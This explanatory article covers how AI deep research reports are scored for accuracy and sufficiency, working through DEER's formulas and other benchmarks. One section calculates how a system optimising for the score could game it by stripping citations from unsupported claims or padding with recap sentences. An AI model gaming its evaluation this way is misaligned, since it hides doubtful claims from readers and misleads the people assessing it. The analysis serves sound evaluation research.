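# Integrity and sufficiency: scoring AI-written research reports for accuracy and for adequate content

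## Why a research report needs two scores

A deep research system is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a long report with citations. The user makes one request and some minutes later receives a report like one a research analyst might write, with sections, tables and often a recommendation. Evaluators ask how much of the report's content is accurate and whether the report contains enough. They tend to score these separately because a report can do well on one and poorly on the other.

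### What the system does

Google launched a deep research product in late 2024, and Perplexity and xAI followed soon after, according to *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025). In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of online sources.

These products work differently from an ordinary chatbot. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a standard model generates an answer in seconds, while the research agent plans, searches several sources and repeats the search as needed before writing. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the process more formally. The system keeps a research state, which consists of the current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. At each step it picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise) and updates the state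 with the result. Searching and reading bring in outside material, and the other three actions produce internal notes. After the last step, the system writes the report from the final state. Errors can occur at any step. If the plan overlooks a topic, the report will probably have a gap, and a misread page may lead to a false sentence.

OpenAI included a sample report with its announcement. The user had asked for iPhone and Android adoption rates, the percentage of people who want to learn another language, and the ten-year change in mobile penetration, for ten developed and ten developing countries, plus advice on where to launch a translation app. The report looks thorough, with a row for each country, a note on sources and ranked recommendations. But for interest in learning a language, the row for Germany gives 86%, which is the share of Europeans who think everyone should speak at least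 one foreign language. France and Italy get the same figure. The row for the United States gives the 70% who regret losing their ability in a foreign language. These figures may all be accurate, but none of them is the percentage of people in that country who want to learn another language.

### Checking a report claim by claim

Nobody can sensibly call a document like that true or false as a whole, and even a sentence is often too big a unit. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined short biographies written by language models. Sentences from ChatGPT carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. *FACTSCORE* therefore broke each text into "atomic facts" and checked them one at a time. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes the procedure as three stages, which are splitting the text into claims,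 finding evidence for each claim, and labeling each claim. Checkers built for deep research reports work in the same order.

A claim is a single statement from a report, small enough to judge right or wrong on its own, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California." Song and colleagues keep only verifiable claims, which outside evidence could confirm or refute. They exclude advice, opinion, and figurative remarks such as the comparison, in one of their sample texts, of the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape.

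Any score that counts claims depends on how the text is split into them. A claim that begins with "he" is useless outside its paragraph, so VERISCORE shows the splitting model up to three sentences before the one being split and up to one after it, which lets the model put in the name. The claims can also be too small. An earlier method, SAFE, split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the remark is true, the text gets credit for four supported claims where a reader would have counted one.

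In the second stage, evaluators choose where to check each claim. Min and colleagues use Wikipedia. Song and colleagues search Google for the claim and keep up to ten results. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a software agent to search the web for every extracted statement, whether or not the report cites a source for it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks the pages that the report itself cites. A true sentence with the wrong link attached can pass the web search but fail the citation check.

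VERISCORE labels a claim supported only if the evidence backs every part of it, contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part, and inconclusive otherwise. When human annotators applied this rule to 320 claims, they found nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged these two groups into a single "unsupported" label, so an unsupported claim may not be false. Often the search just didn't find enough evidence to decide. Wang and colleagues keep the two cases separate by labeling claims Right, Wrong or Unknown.

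### The LLM judge

Human checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues spent about $4 on each biography, and the biographies were only about 110 to 155 words long. Long reports are now checked mostly by an LLM judge, a language model that grades text or checks claims. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the evaluator gives the judge a set of criteria to apply to another model's output. In a typical evaluation of a deep research system, one model splits the report into claims, the same model or another labels them, and a judge also checks the report against a list of what it should contain.

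The judges do fairly well on single claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three of them with a human annotator on 101 claims, 55 of which the annotator considered supported and 46 unsupported. The judges agreed with the annotator on 90% to 95% of the claims. Two humans who had labelled an earlier batch of 49 claims agreed with each other on 87.8%. In a comparison with a second annotator, one of the judges, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted, and the researchers thought the model had applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Some apparent errors by judges are probably disagreements about how much support a claim needs.

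Percentages of agreement can flatter a judge, though. Suppose nine in ten claims in some report are supported. A judge that labels everything "supported", without looking at any evidence, will agree with a careful human 90% of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. The lazy judge gets a kappa of zero. In the balanced sample of 101 claims chance agreement is about one half, so 90% agreement works out at a kappa of roughly 0.8, which is good. It is not always so good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, and on a standard task of picking the better of two chatbot answers, an agreement of 85% came to a kappa of only about 0.48. They also found two judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly and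 yet leaned towards an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that sees one claim at a time has no pair to be biased about. Still, the finding is a warning against treating a judge's consistency as evidence that it is right.

*DeepFact* (2026) reports that even experts in the field are unreliable when they label claims from deep research reports. It therefore treats the "correct" labels as provisional and revises them whenever a human or machine challenger produces stronger evidence.

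Judges do much worse with broad questions. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) asked judges for one overall rating on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and got less than 60% agreement with humans even from the best models of the time. A judge that had formed a good general impression rarely examined the report in detail. The researchers replaced overall ratings with checklists, searches for specific errors and direct comparisons of two reports. Claim checking is attractive for the same reason, because it replaces one vague question with many narrow ones, though somebody then has to turn the answers into a score.

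### Precision and recall

The simplest way to score accuracy is to measure precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked. Precision is usually paired with recall, which comes from the study of search engines, where it means the share of relevant results that a search finds. For a report, recall would be the share of the facts it should contain that it does contain.

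Two imaginary reports address the same question. Report A makes 10 claims, all of them right, while Report B makes 100, of which 80 are right.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 10 | 100 |
| Supported | 10 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 0 | 20 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Report A has higher precision (1.0 against 0.8), but report B has more supported claims (80 against 10). Neither number shows which report serves the reader better, because that depends on what the reader needed to know.

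Suppose the question calls for 20 particular facts, and A's ten claims are all among them. A's recall is then 10/20, or 0.5. If B's 80 correct claims include all 20 facts, its recall is 1.0 and it is the only report that answers the question, though nothing marks which 20 of its claims are wrong. If they include only four of the facts, B's recall is 0.2, and its reader has gone through ten times as many claims as A's reader, picked up 20 errors, and learned fewer of the facts they needed. It also matters which claims are wrong. An error in a historical aside may do no harm, while one wrong figure under the main recommendation could ruin the whole report. Precision doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that Min and colleagues state openly.

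Precision does not detect gaps because the three-step check starts from the text of the report. A fact that the report leaves out never becomes a claim, so nobody looks for evidence about it or labels it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *DRBench Pro* that factuality checks "cannot penalize omitted knowledge". Min and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model may do better on it by writing fewer facts. They also average only over the prompts that a model answers, so a refusal does not lower its score.

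Recall is also insufficient by itself, because a report can cover the required content and still get it wrong. One task in LiveResearchBench is to find the size of the US market for enterprise AI services in 2024–2025. As Wang and colleagues word it, one checklist item for this task is whether the report provides the market size for those years. A report with an invented figure would pass that item. Catching the error requires checking the figure against evidence, which is why Wang and colleagues score accuracy separately.

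### Integrity, and two senses of sufficiency

Evaluators use different names for the two demands. Chen and colleagues call them factuality and comprehensiveness, while Huang and colleagues call them factuality and coverage. The names integrity and sufficiency come from *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert-level reports. Integrity is the demand for accuracy, measured at its simplest as the share of verifiable claims that are supported. Sufficiency is the demand for adequate content.

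Recall is the share of the facts a good report would include that actually appear in the report. Measuring it requires a complete list of those facts, which nobody has for an open question. Evaluators have found two ways around this problem, and both are called "sufficiency".

One way to score sufficiency is to count the supported claims, citations or sources in a report. Song and colleagues set a target number of claims and give full recall to any text with at least that many supported ones. Their target is the median number of claims produced by the models under test, so it doesn't depend on which facts the question called for. They write that an ideal text should "not be too short or incomplete". Counting claims can detect a text that is too short, but it can miss one that is long and still incomplete.

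The other way is to measure coverage, the share of what the question calls for that the report contains. Someone must first write down what the question calls for, usually as a rubric, a list of items that a good answer should satisfy. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a list of 173 questions that a briefing for a sales team should address, with a judge scoring how well the report deals with each. A rubric takes work to write, and it can leave out something that matters. Counting supported claims works on any topic without preparation, and a higher count will often go with better coverage if most of the supported claims are relevant.

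Report B beats Report A eight to one on amount, whatever the question was, but either report could win on coverage. The two measures also differ in the OpenAI example. If the European survey did find 86%, the figure in the German row is a supported claim, so it adds one to the amount and doesn't lower precision. But it would not satisfy a rubric item on the share of Germans who want to learn another language.

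## The DEER benchmark and its formulas for both scores

The terms integrity and sufficiency come from DEER, a benchmark whose formulas are simple enough to work through by hand. Most of its developers work at LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean group LG. Han and colleagues posted a first version in December 2025 and presented the final one in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

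The benchmark has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subjects. Han and colleagues chose questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with short answers. Experts in each subject rewrote them as report topics and removed anything that gave the answer away. One task is to explain when value iteration converges geometrically. Value iteration is a standard way of computing the best decisions in an uncertain environment by repeated approximation. An expert listed 12 elements that the report for this task must contain, including a formal proof of convergence and at least one case in which the guarantee fails.

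Each report gets a score out of 10 on seven dimensions. Five of these are Request Fulfillment, Analytical Soundness, Structural Coherence, Format & Style, and Ethics & Compliance. An LLM judge (GPT-5.2) scores them by going through 101 rubric items with the expert's list at hand. For the other two, Information Integrity and Information Sufficiency, a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, extracts and checks the report's claims, and formulas turn the counts into scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of all seven.

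### Claim types and back-tracking

Unlike Song and colleagues, Han and colleagues keep every statement, including opinions and summaries, and classify each by type. The model processes 20 sentences at a time, with the full report as context, because language models tend to skip claims when they process a long document all at once. If only part of a sentence is cited, the model splits the sentence into two claims and classifies each one.

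| Type | Description | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has a citation in its own sentence | Multi-junction solar cells exceed 45% efficiency in the laboratory | Checked against the source |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | The gain comes from the layered structure | Checked against the inherited source |
| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | These findings confirm earlier solar-cell studies | Checked against the inherited source |
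| D | Recaps the report or describes its structure | This paper has reviewed recent advances in solar technology | Accepted without a check |
| E | Needs no citation, such as common knowledge or the author's opinion | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy | Accepted without a check |
| F | Needs evidence but has no traceable source in the report | These panels last 50 years without degradation | No check and no credit |

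Types B and C depend on a step that Han and colleagues call back-tracking. Writers often cite a source once and then continue for several sentences on the same matter, and a checker that looked only at sentences with citation markers would ignore the rest. In DEER the model records which earlier sentences an uncited claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. If $C(s)$ is the set of citations in sentence $s$, and $R(s)$ is the set of earlier sentences that $s$ depends on, then the citations to check are

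$$V(s) = C(s) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s)} C(k).$$

The remark about the layered structure has no citation of its own, so $C(s)$ is empty. Because the remark depends on the sentence about 45% efficiency, the checker looks for support for it in that sentence's source.

Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 claims that the model had correctly typed as B or C. About 71% of the citations it attached were correct, and it found about 74% of the correct ones. They also tried attaching every citation within a fixed distance of the claim. With the widest window, this found 93% of the correct citations, but only 56% of the citations it attached were correct.

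Once a claim has its citations, the checker opens the cited page and compares the claim with the passages that look most relevant. It labels the claim "supported" if the page states or clearly implies it. For example, a claim of "above 45%" counts as supported if the source reports 46.2%. The other labels are "conflict", "not supported", and "error", the last for pages that won't load or are behind a paywall.

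Han and colleagues define "Claim Factuality" as the share of claims that the report's own sources support. If the report copies a wrong population figure from a web page, the claim therefore counts as factual. The calculation leaves out type F claims, even when anyone could look them up, as with how long a solar panel lasts. Han and colleagues use "verifiable claims" more narrowly than usual, to mean only types A to C, which come with a source.

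### The Integrity formulas

Information Integrity combines six measures, illustrated here with an invented report that contains 120 claims. Of these, 80 are of types A to C, 25 are of types D and E, and 15 are of type F. The sources support 68 of the 80 claims of types A to C. The report has 100 citations to 25 references, and 80 of the citations support the claims they accompany. Twenty of the references support at least one claim, and 15 of those 20 come from reliable publishers. Two references fail to load.

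| Measure | Formula | Invented report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Factuality | Supported claims of types A–C ÷ all claims of types A–C | 68 ÷ 80 | 8.5 |
| Citation Support | Supporting citations ÷ all citations | 80 ÷ 100 | 8.0 |
| Reference Support | References that support a claim ÷ all references shown | 20 ÷ 25 | 8.0 |
| Reference Reproducibility | 1 − (references that fail to load ÷ references used) | 1 − 2 ÷ 25 | 9.2 |
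| Reference Reliability | Reliable references that support a claim ÷ references used | 15 ÷ 25 | 6.0 |
| Reference Diversity | Evenness of citations across references (see below) | | 9.6 |

The first five measures are ratios multiplied by 10. For Reference Reliability, the checking model classifies each source as reliable or unreliable. Its instructions give academic journals and official statistics as examples of reliable sources, and personal blogs and social media posts as examples of unreliable ones.

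Reference Diversity uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Let $N$ be the number of references used and $s_i$ the share of all citations that go to reference $i$. Then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2, \qquad \text{Diversity} = 10 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{HHI} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}\right).$$

The score is 10 when every reference gets the same number of citations, and it approaches 0 as one reference gets nearly all of them. If five references in the invented report get 12 citations each and the other twenty get two each, the index is 0.08, $1/N$ is 0.04, and the score is 9.6. The measure is lenient. If one reference had half of the 100 citations and the other 24 shared the rest equally, the report would still score 7.7. A report with only three references can score 10 if it cites them equally often, because the formula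 measures only evenness and the number of references counts under Sufficiency.

The invented report's score for reference quality is the average of Reproducibility and Reliability, 7.6. Averaging that score with the other four measures gives an Integrity score of 8.3.

Claim Factuality makes up only a fifth of the Integrity score. The rest concerns citations and sources, so a report could have mediocre claims and still do well on Integrity if its references were sound. The parts are probably correlated, because an unsupported claim of type A to C usually has a citation that also fails. Still, Claim Factuality alone is a better measure of how many of a report's claims hold up.

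### The Sufficiency formulas

Information Sufficiency is the average of four measures. The first is a ratio:

$$\text{Evidence Coverage} = 10 \times \frac{\text{claims of types A, B and C}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

For the invented report, this is 80 out of 120, or 6.7. Evidence Coverage is the share of the report's own statements that have a traceable source, whether or not the source supports them. Despite its name, it does not measure how much of the question the report covers.

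The other three measures are counts:

- **Information Amount:** supported claims of types A to C, plus all claims of types D and E.
- **Citation Amount:** citations that support their claims.
- **Reference Amount:** references that support at least one claim.

Counting types D and E as information is a little surprising, since nobody has checked them. An earlier version of the paper defined Information Amount as supported claims only. The Sufficiency scores in the two versions are almost identical, so probably only the description changed, not the calculation.

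A step function turns each count $N$ into a score. The published formula simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(1,\ \min(10,\ \lceil N/D \rceil)\bigr).$$

The half-brackets mean round up to a whole number, and the divisor $D$ is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references. The invented report has 68 + 25 = 93 claims that count towards Information Amount. Dividing by 15 gives 6.2, which rounds up to a score of 7. Its 80 supporting citations score 8 and its 20 supporting references score 5. With an Evidence Coverage score of 6.7, the Sufficiency score is also 6.7.

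A count earns the maximum score of 10 once $N/D$ is above 9, so the smallest count that does so is $9D + 1$, which gives targets of 136 claims, 91 citations and 37 references. The targets are the same for every question, so a proof about value iteration and a survey of a historical period both need 37 supporting references for a 10, although a good proof might need only a handful.

Long reports may easily reach the target for claims. Human annotators extracted 728 claims from two reports, an average of 364 per report. A report with that many claims would need credit for fewer than two in five of them to get full marks on Information Amount. The target for references seems harder to reach. In a sample of sub-scores that Han and colleagues showed at the conference, Reference Amount was 4.2. A single report can only get a whole number, so this figure is presumably an average, and it corresponds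 to roughly 15 supporting references.

At the lower end, a count of zero still earns one point. A report with no citations and 136 statements of common knowledge would score 0 for Evidence Coverage, 10 for Information Amount, and 1 for each of the other two, which averages to 3.0. This is a strange result for a measure of external information, and it matters when interpreting the Sufficiency scores of models that had no web access.

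None of the four measures depends on what the question asked for. Huang and colleagues distinguish checking what a report states from finding omissions by comparing it with a reference list of facts, and DEER's Sufficiency uses no such list. DEER penalises missing content under Request Fulfillment, where the judge has the expert's list of required elements. A report on value iteration that leaves out the case in which convergence fails loses marks there, but its Sufficiency score doesn't change. DEER's Sufficiency is therefore mainly a measure of amount, and coverage by rubric is scored separately.

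### Two changes to the invented report

The formulas can be used to calculate how a change to a report affects both scores. The two examples below are calculations on the invented report, not experiments that Han and colleagues ran.

In the first, the system deletes the citations from the 12 unsupported claims and leaves the wording alone. If back-tracking finds no other citation for them, all 12 become type F and drop out of Claim Factuality, which is now 68 out of 68, or 10. Evidence Coverage falls from 6.7 to 5.7, because only 68 of the 120 claims now have a source. Information Amount stays at 7. If each of the 12 claims had one citation, 80 of the remaining 88 citations are supporting, so Citation Support also rises.

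In the second case, the system keeps the original text and adds 30 recap sentences, each with one claim of type D. Information Amount rises from 93 claims to 123, and its score from 7 to 9. Evidence Coverage falls to 5.3, because the report now has 150 claims and 80 of them have a source.

| | Original | 12 claims lose their sources | 30 recap sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Factuality | 8.5 | 10 | 8.5 |
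| Citation Support | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Evidence Coverage | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Information Amount | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Integrity (all measures) | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Sufficiency (all measures) | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

(The remaining measures stay at their original values. In the first change Reference Diversity would shift slightly, depending on which references lost citations.)

The first change makes the report worse for its reader, who still has the same 12 doubtful claims but no longer has links to check them with. Even so, Integrity rises by about half a point and Sufficiency falls by a quarter of a point, so their average goes up. The second change adds nothing the reader didn't already have, yet Sufficiency rises by about 0.2. These score changes are small on a ten-point scale, but they go in the wrong direction, and a system that optimised for the score could make them larger.

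Back-tracking makes the first change harder to carry out. If one of the 12 claims elaborates on a cited sentence, removing its own citation accomplishes little, because the claim inherits the citation of the sentence before it. It becomes type B, the checker compares it with that source, and it probably fails again. A claim avoids this check only if no citation clearly covers it, as with a bare figure in a paragraph about something else. The model is instructed not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim unless it clearly does. This rule is sensible for honest reports, but it still allows claims to avoid the check in this way.

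The second change also has a limit, because the type D label is meant for simple remarks about structure. A recap that repeats a specific finding should count as type C and inherit the original citation, but that would help the report even more. If all 30 recap claims were of type C and supported, Information Amount would still be 9, Evidence Coverage would rise to 7.3 and Claim Factuality to 8.9. The report would get the same scores for 30 new, well-sourced facts, because the formulas have no term that discounts repetition.

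### How the systems scored

Han and colleagues ran 16 configurations on the benchmark. They were plain language models without web access, reasoning models with their makers' built-in search, and five deep research systems. The table shows a selection and includes Request Fulfillment alongside the two scores because that is the dimension that missing content lowers. The overall mean covers all seven dimensions.

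| System | Request Fulfillment | Integrity | Sufficiency | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | 4.79 | 6.97 | 6.89 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 4.66 | 5.90 | 7.61 | 6.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, deep research | 4.22 | 6.44 | 7.90 | 6.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, deep research | 4.51 | 5.96 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 4.57 | 6.92 | 7.62 | 6.41 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 5.50 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
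| GPT-5.2, without search | 5.54 | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |

These models are all from 2025, and the OpenAI reports date from August of that year, so the ranking doesn't show how current systems compare.

The results for OpenAI's and Gemini's systems show why two scores might be useful. Their overall means are nearly the same, at 6.50 and 6.42, but OpenAI's system scored about one point higher on Integrity and 0.7 lower on Sufficiency. A system can still score high on both. Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary search came within 0.05 of the best Integrity score and had the second-best Sufficiency score, while its deep research mode did worse on both.

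GPT-5.2 with search has the best overall mean, despite scoring only 5.57 for Integrity and 6.17 for Sufficiency. It leads every other system with web access on the other five dimensions. Integrity makes up one seventh of the mean, so a system can come first on DEER while several others have better-supported claims and sources. Anyone choosing a system for work where errors have serious consequences would want to see the score for each dimension.

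The Qwen system is the clearest evidence that DEER's Sufficiency score measures an amount. It had the highest Sufficiency score of all 16 configurations but tied for the lowest Request Fulfillment score. GPT-5.2 without search had the highest Request Fulfillment score but a Sufficiency score of only 4.16. Request Fulfillment also covers a report's scope and helpfulness, so it isn't a pure measure of missing content. But if Sufficiency tracked how much of the request a report covered, these systems would probably not rank so differently on the two scores.

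Han and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models without search generally scored higher on the report-quality dimensions than the same models with search or in a deep research system. They suggest that adding a lot of outside material can make the problem definition and the structure of the argument less clear. The difference is tiny for GPT-5.2, which scored 5.50 on Request Fulfillment with search and 5.54 without. It is larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 5.08 without search.

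### How far the scores have been validated

The validation of DEER is uneven, and the two scores at issue here have had the weaker part of it.

To compare the LLM judges with human experts, Han and colleagues took 45 reports on 15 tasks and paid two specialists in the subject to rate the overall quality of each, which took about an hour and a half per report. The experts' ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.73 on average (1 is a perfect linear relationship) and with each other at 0.81. Each correlation covers only the three reports on one task, so the individual values are noisy, though averaging over 15 tasks and five judge models helps. The judges' scores came from the five report-quality dimensions, so the comparison provides no evidence about Integrity or Sufficiency.

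The test for length bias also left out Sufficiency. Across 800 reports, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between word count and the report-quality score (−0.02). One would expect Sufficiency to correlate with length, because a longer report has more room for claims, citations and references.

For Integrity and Sufficiency, they instead checked whether the scores depend on which model does the checking. They scored 90 reports on computer science and AI once each with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.934 for Integrity and 0.936 for Sufficiency. Another of their statistics implies that, ignoring ties, two checkers put a given pair of reports in the same order about 87% of the time. This is good agreement, and it means that the ranking isn't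 just a result of using GPT-5-mini. It doesn't show that the ranking is right, since three models with the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

In a comparison with human work, GPT-5-mini recovered about 92% of the claims that people had found. It was much less good at assigning types, with an F1 score of 69 out of 100 (F1 combines how many of the assigned labels are correct with how many of the correct labels the model finds). Type errors matter a great deal because the type decides which formulas include a claim. A type B claim labelled F is left out of Claim Factuality, and a type F claim labelled E adds to Information Amount with no evidence behind it. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, extracted more of the claims but was worse at assigning types, with an F1 score of 59.

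For the support labels, two people independently checked 100 claims against their sources and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. They settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 82 supported and 5 not supported, and the other 13 claims were apparently dropped because their source pages would not load. *DeepFact* shows that expert labels can be wrong, but checking whether a page supports a claim is a narrower task than checking whether the claim is true.

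On this set, the chosen checker agreed with the human labels 77% of the time. A judge that labelled every claim "supported" would have matched them on 82 of the 87 usable claims, or 94%. Han and colleagues tried 18 settings for this version of the checker, and none exceeded 82% agreement.

The checker must also have erred mostly by failing to recognise supported claims. An accuracy of 77% on 87 claims means about 20 mistakes, and only five of the claims were unsupported, so at least 15 of the mistakes involved supported claims. If that rate held in general, Claim Factuality scores would be too low. The invented report, with 68 supported claims out of 80, would get credit for about 12 fewer and score around 7.0 instead of 8.5. Part of the cause is probably that, to save money, the checker is given only the two most relevant passages from each source. When it was given the whole page, its F1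 score rose from 87 to 92, but checking a thousand claims cost $3.46 instead of $0.95.

Because a set with only five unsupported claims could not show whether the checker catches errors, Han and colleagues built a second set by altering supported claims. They reversed the meaning of some, changed the numbers in others, and had people confirm that the altered versions were false or unsupported. The checker was right on 88.5% of this set. This is evidence that it can recognise wrong claims, since a checker that always answered "supported" would get every altered claim wrong. However, the altered claims may be easier to catch than natural errors. A reversed sentence contradicts its source, whereas a deep research system is more likely to stretch what a source says, or to attach a figure to a slightly different question, as OpenAI's sample report did with the European language survey.

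## Integrity: what it means for a claim to be accurate

DEER's checker counts a claim as factual if the report's own sources support it. That is one of three standards an evaluator might apply. A claim can be true. A search can turn up reliable evidence for it, whatever the report cites. Or the source that the report cites can support it. Readers presumably care most about truth, but no checker can observe truth directly, so automated scores use evidence or citations as a stand-in. The three standards agree on most claims, but they come apart in cases like these:

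| Claim | Is it true? | Would a search support it? | Does its citation support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with the wrong link attached | Yes | Yes | No |
| False, copied faithfully from a bad source | No | Depends on which pages the search finds | Yes |
| True, but nobody has put it online | Yes | No | There is no page to check |
| Reliable sources disagree about it | Unsettled | Depends on the rule for conflicts | Yes, if the report cites the side it agrees with |

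### Where the standards disagree

A real source with a working link may still not support the claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for reports on Chinese law, gives the example of a report that cites a genuine appellate judgment and states that the court treated a family property arrangement as a gift contract. One litigant had argued this, and the court rejected it. The claim fails all three standards, but a checker that only confirmed that the case exists would pass it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern across 14 models. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three things measured, and it fell as the models searched more.

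The opposite problem is a false claim that matches its source. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *DREAM* with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct claim and a plausible false one, each with a source that supported it. They then replaced more and more of the correct claims with the false ones. The citation check from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, gave the same score at every step, even when all the claims were false. DREAM's own fact check ignores the citations and searches for evidence independently, and its score fell roughly in line with the true error rate. The design guaranteed that the citation check's score would stay the same, so the experiment shows that such checks miss this kind of error, but not how many real errors are of this kind. Independent searching doesn't remove the problem either, because a falsehood that many websites repeat could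 pass both checks.

Claims with no source page pose a different problem, because some rest on private knowledge while others are the report's own arithmetic. If a report cites mobile penetration of 62% in one year and 91% ten years later, and says that it rose by 29 points, perhaps no web page contains the figure 29. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a factuality score that allows for this. It is used in training a language model at Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher. If a claim has no support of its own, a judge checks whether it follows from claims that have already passed, and gives it full credit if it does.

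When sources conflict, the verdict depends on a rule that the evaluator has to choose. Under the rule in *DeepFact*, a claim is supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicts any part of it, and it is inconclusive if the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution. *DeepFact* examined, for example, the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The study behind the claim found no increase, but later studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The later studies also covered a broader set of conditions, so it isn't clear that they contradict the claim.

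When sources disagree, a careful report would describe the disagreement, and a checker should not penalize it for that. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* planted false claims in the files given to a research system. Its judge counts a planted claim against a report only if the report presents the claim as true. A report that mentions the claim but describes the evidence as conflicting is not penalized.

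### Unknown claims and the denominator

DeepResearchEval, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, applies the evidence standard. Its agent doesn't check every sentence. It picks out the main statements that public sources could settle, especially those with numbers, dates, events or names, and gives each one a label:

- **Right:** the statement matches reliable public information.
- **Wrong:** reliable sources contradict the statement, or it mixes accurate and inaccurate content.
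- **Unknown:** the agent found too little information, or could confirm only part of the statement.

These rules don't resolve conflicts between sources. If one reliable source supports a statement and another contradicts it, the statement meets the descriptions of both Right and Wrong.

The treatment of unknowns can change the score a lot. Suppose a report has 80 right claims, 5 wrong and 15 unknown. Its precision is either

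$$\frac{80}{80+5+15} = 0.80 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{80}{80+5} = 0.94.$$

If the labels are correct, the share of true claims is between 0.80 (if every unknown claim is false) and 0.95 (if every one is true). The 0.94 figure assumes that unknown claims are true about as often as the rest. This is probably too generous, because a search tends to find nothing about an invented detail. 0.80 is a safer guide to what a reader can rely on, but the remaining 0.20 is not an error rate, because it includes unknown claims that may be true.

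Wang and colleagues count unknowns against the report. The table shows the average number of statements per report with each label for seven of their nine systems, all from 2025. The last column is a recalculation without the unknowns.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Precision, unknowns counted | Precision, unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
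| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Grok 4 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Leaving out the unknowns puts OpenAI ahead of DeepSeek and Claude ahead of Grok, though these pairs were already close. The change in the scores matters more than the change in ranking. Perplexity's score implies that two in five statements are bad if unknowns are counted, and one in five if they are left out. Across all nine systems, Unknown labels outnumber Wrong labels by about 2.5 to 1, so the reports lose most of their points on statements that the agent never showed to be false. A more persistent search would settle some of these statements and change the scores of the same reports.

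The labels are also uncertain. Four experts labelled 80 of the statements and agreed with the agent on 73%, counting Wrong and Unknown as one label. Another expert then reviewed 20 of the disagreements with the help of GPT-5.2 and sided with the agent in 70% of them. The agent's accuracy may therefore be higher than 73%, though GPT-5.2 is closely related to the agent's own model, GPT-5-mini.

### Partial support and central errors

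Many claims are partly right. DeepResearchEval and VERISCORE give them no credit, whereas the score in *Thomson* gives half. A claim earns 1 point if the cited documents fully support it, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the citation is irrelevant, and 0 if the documents contradict it. The score is the average over all claims. Suppose that 10 of the 15 unknown claims above have partial support and the other five have no citation. The score is then

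$$\frac{80 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 0}{100} = 0.855.$$

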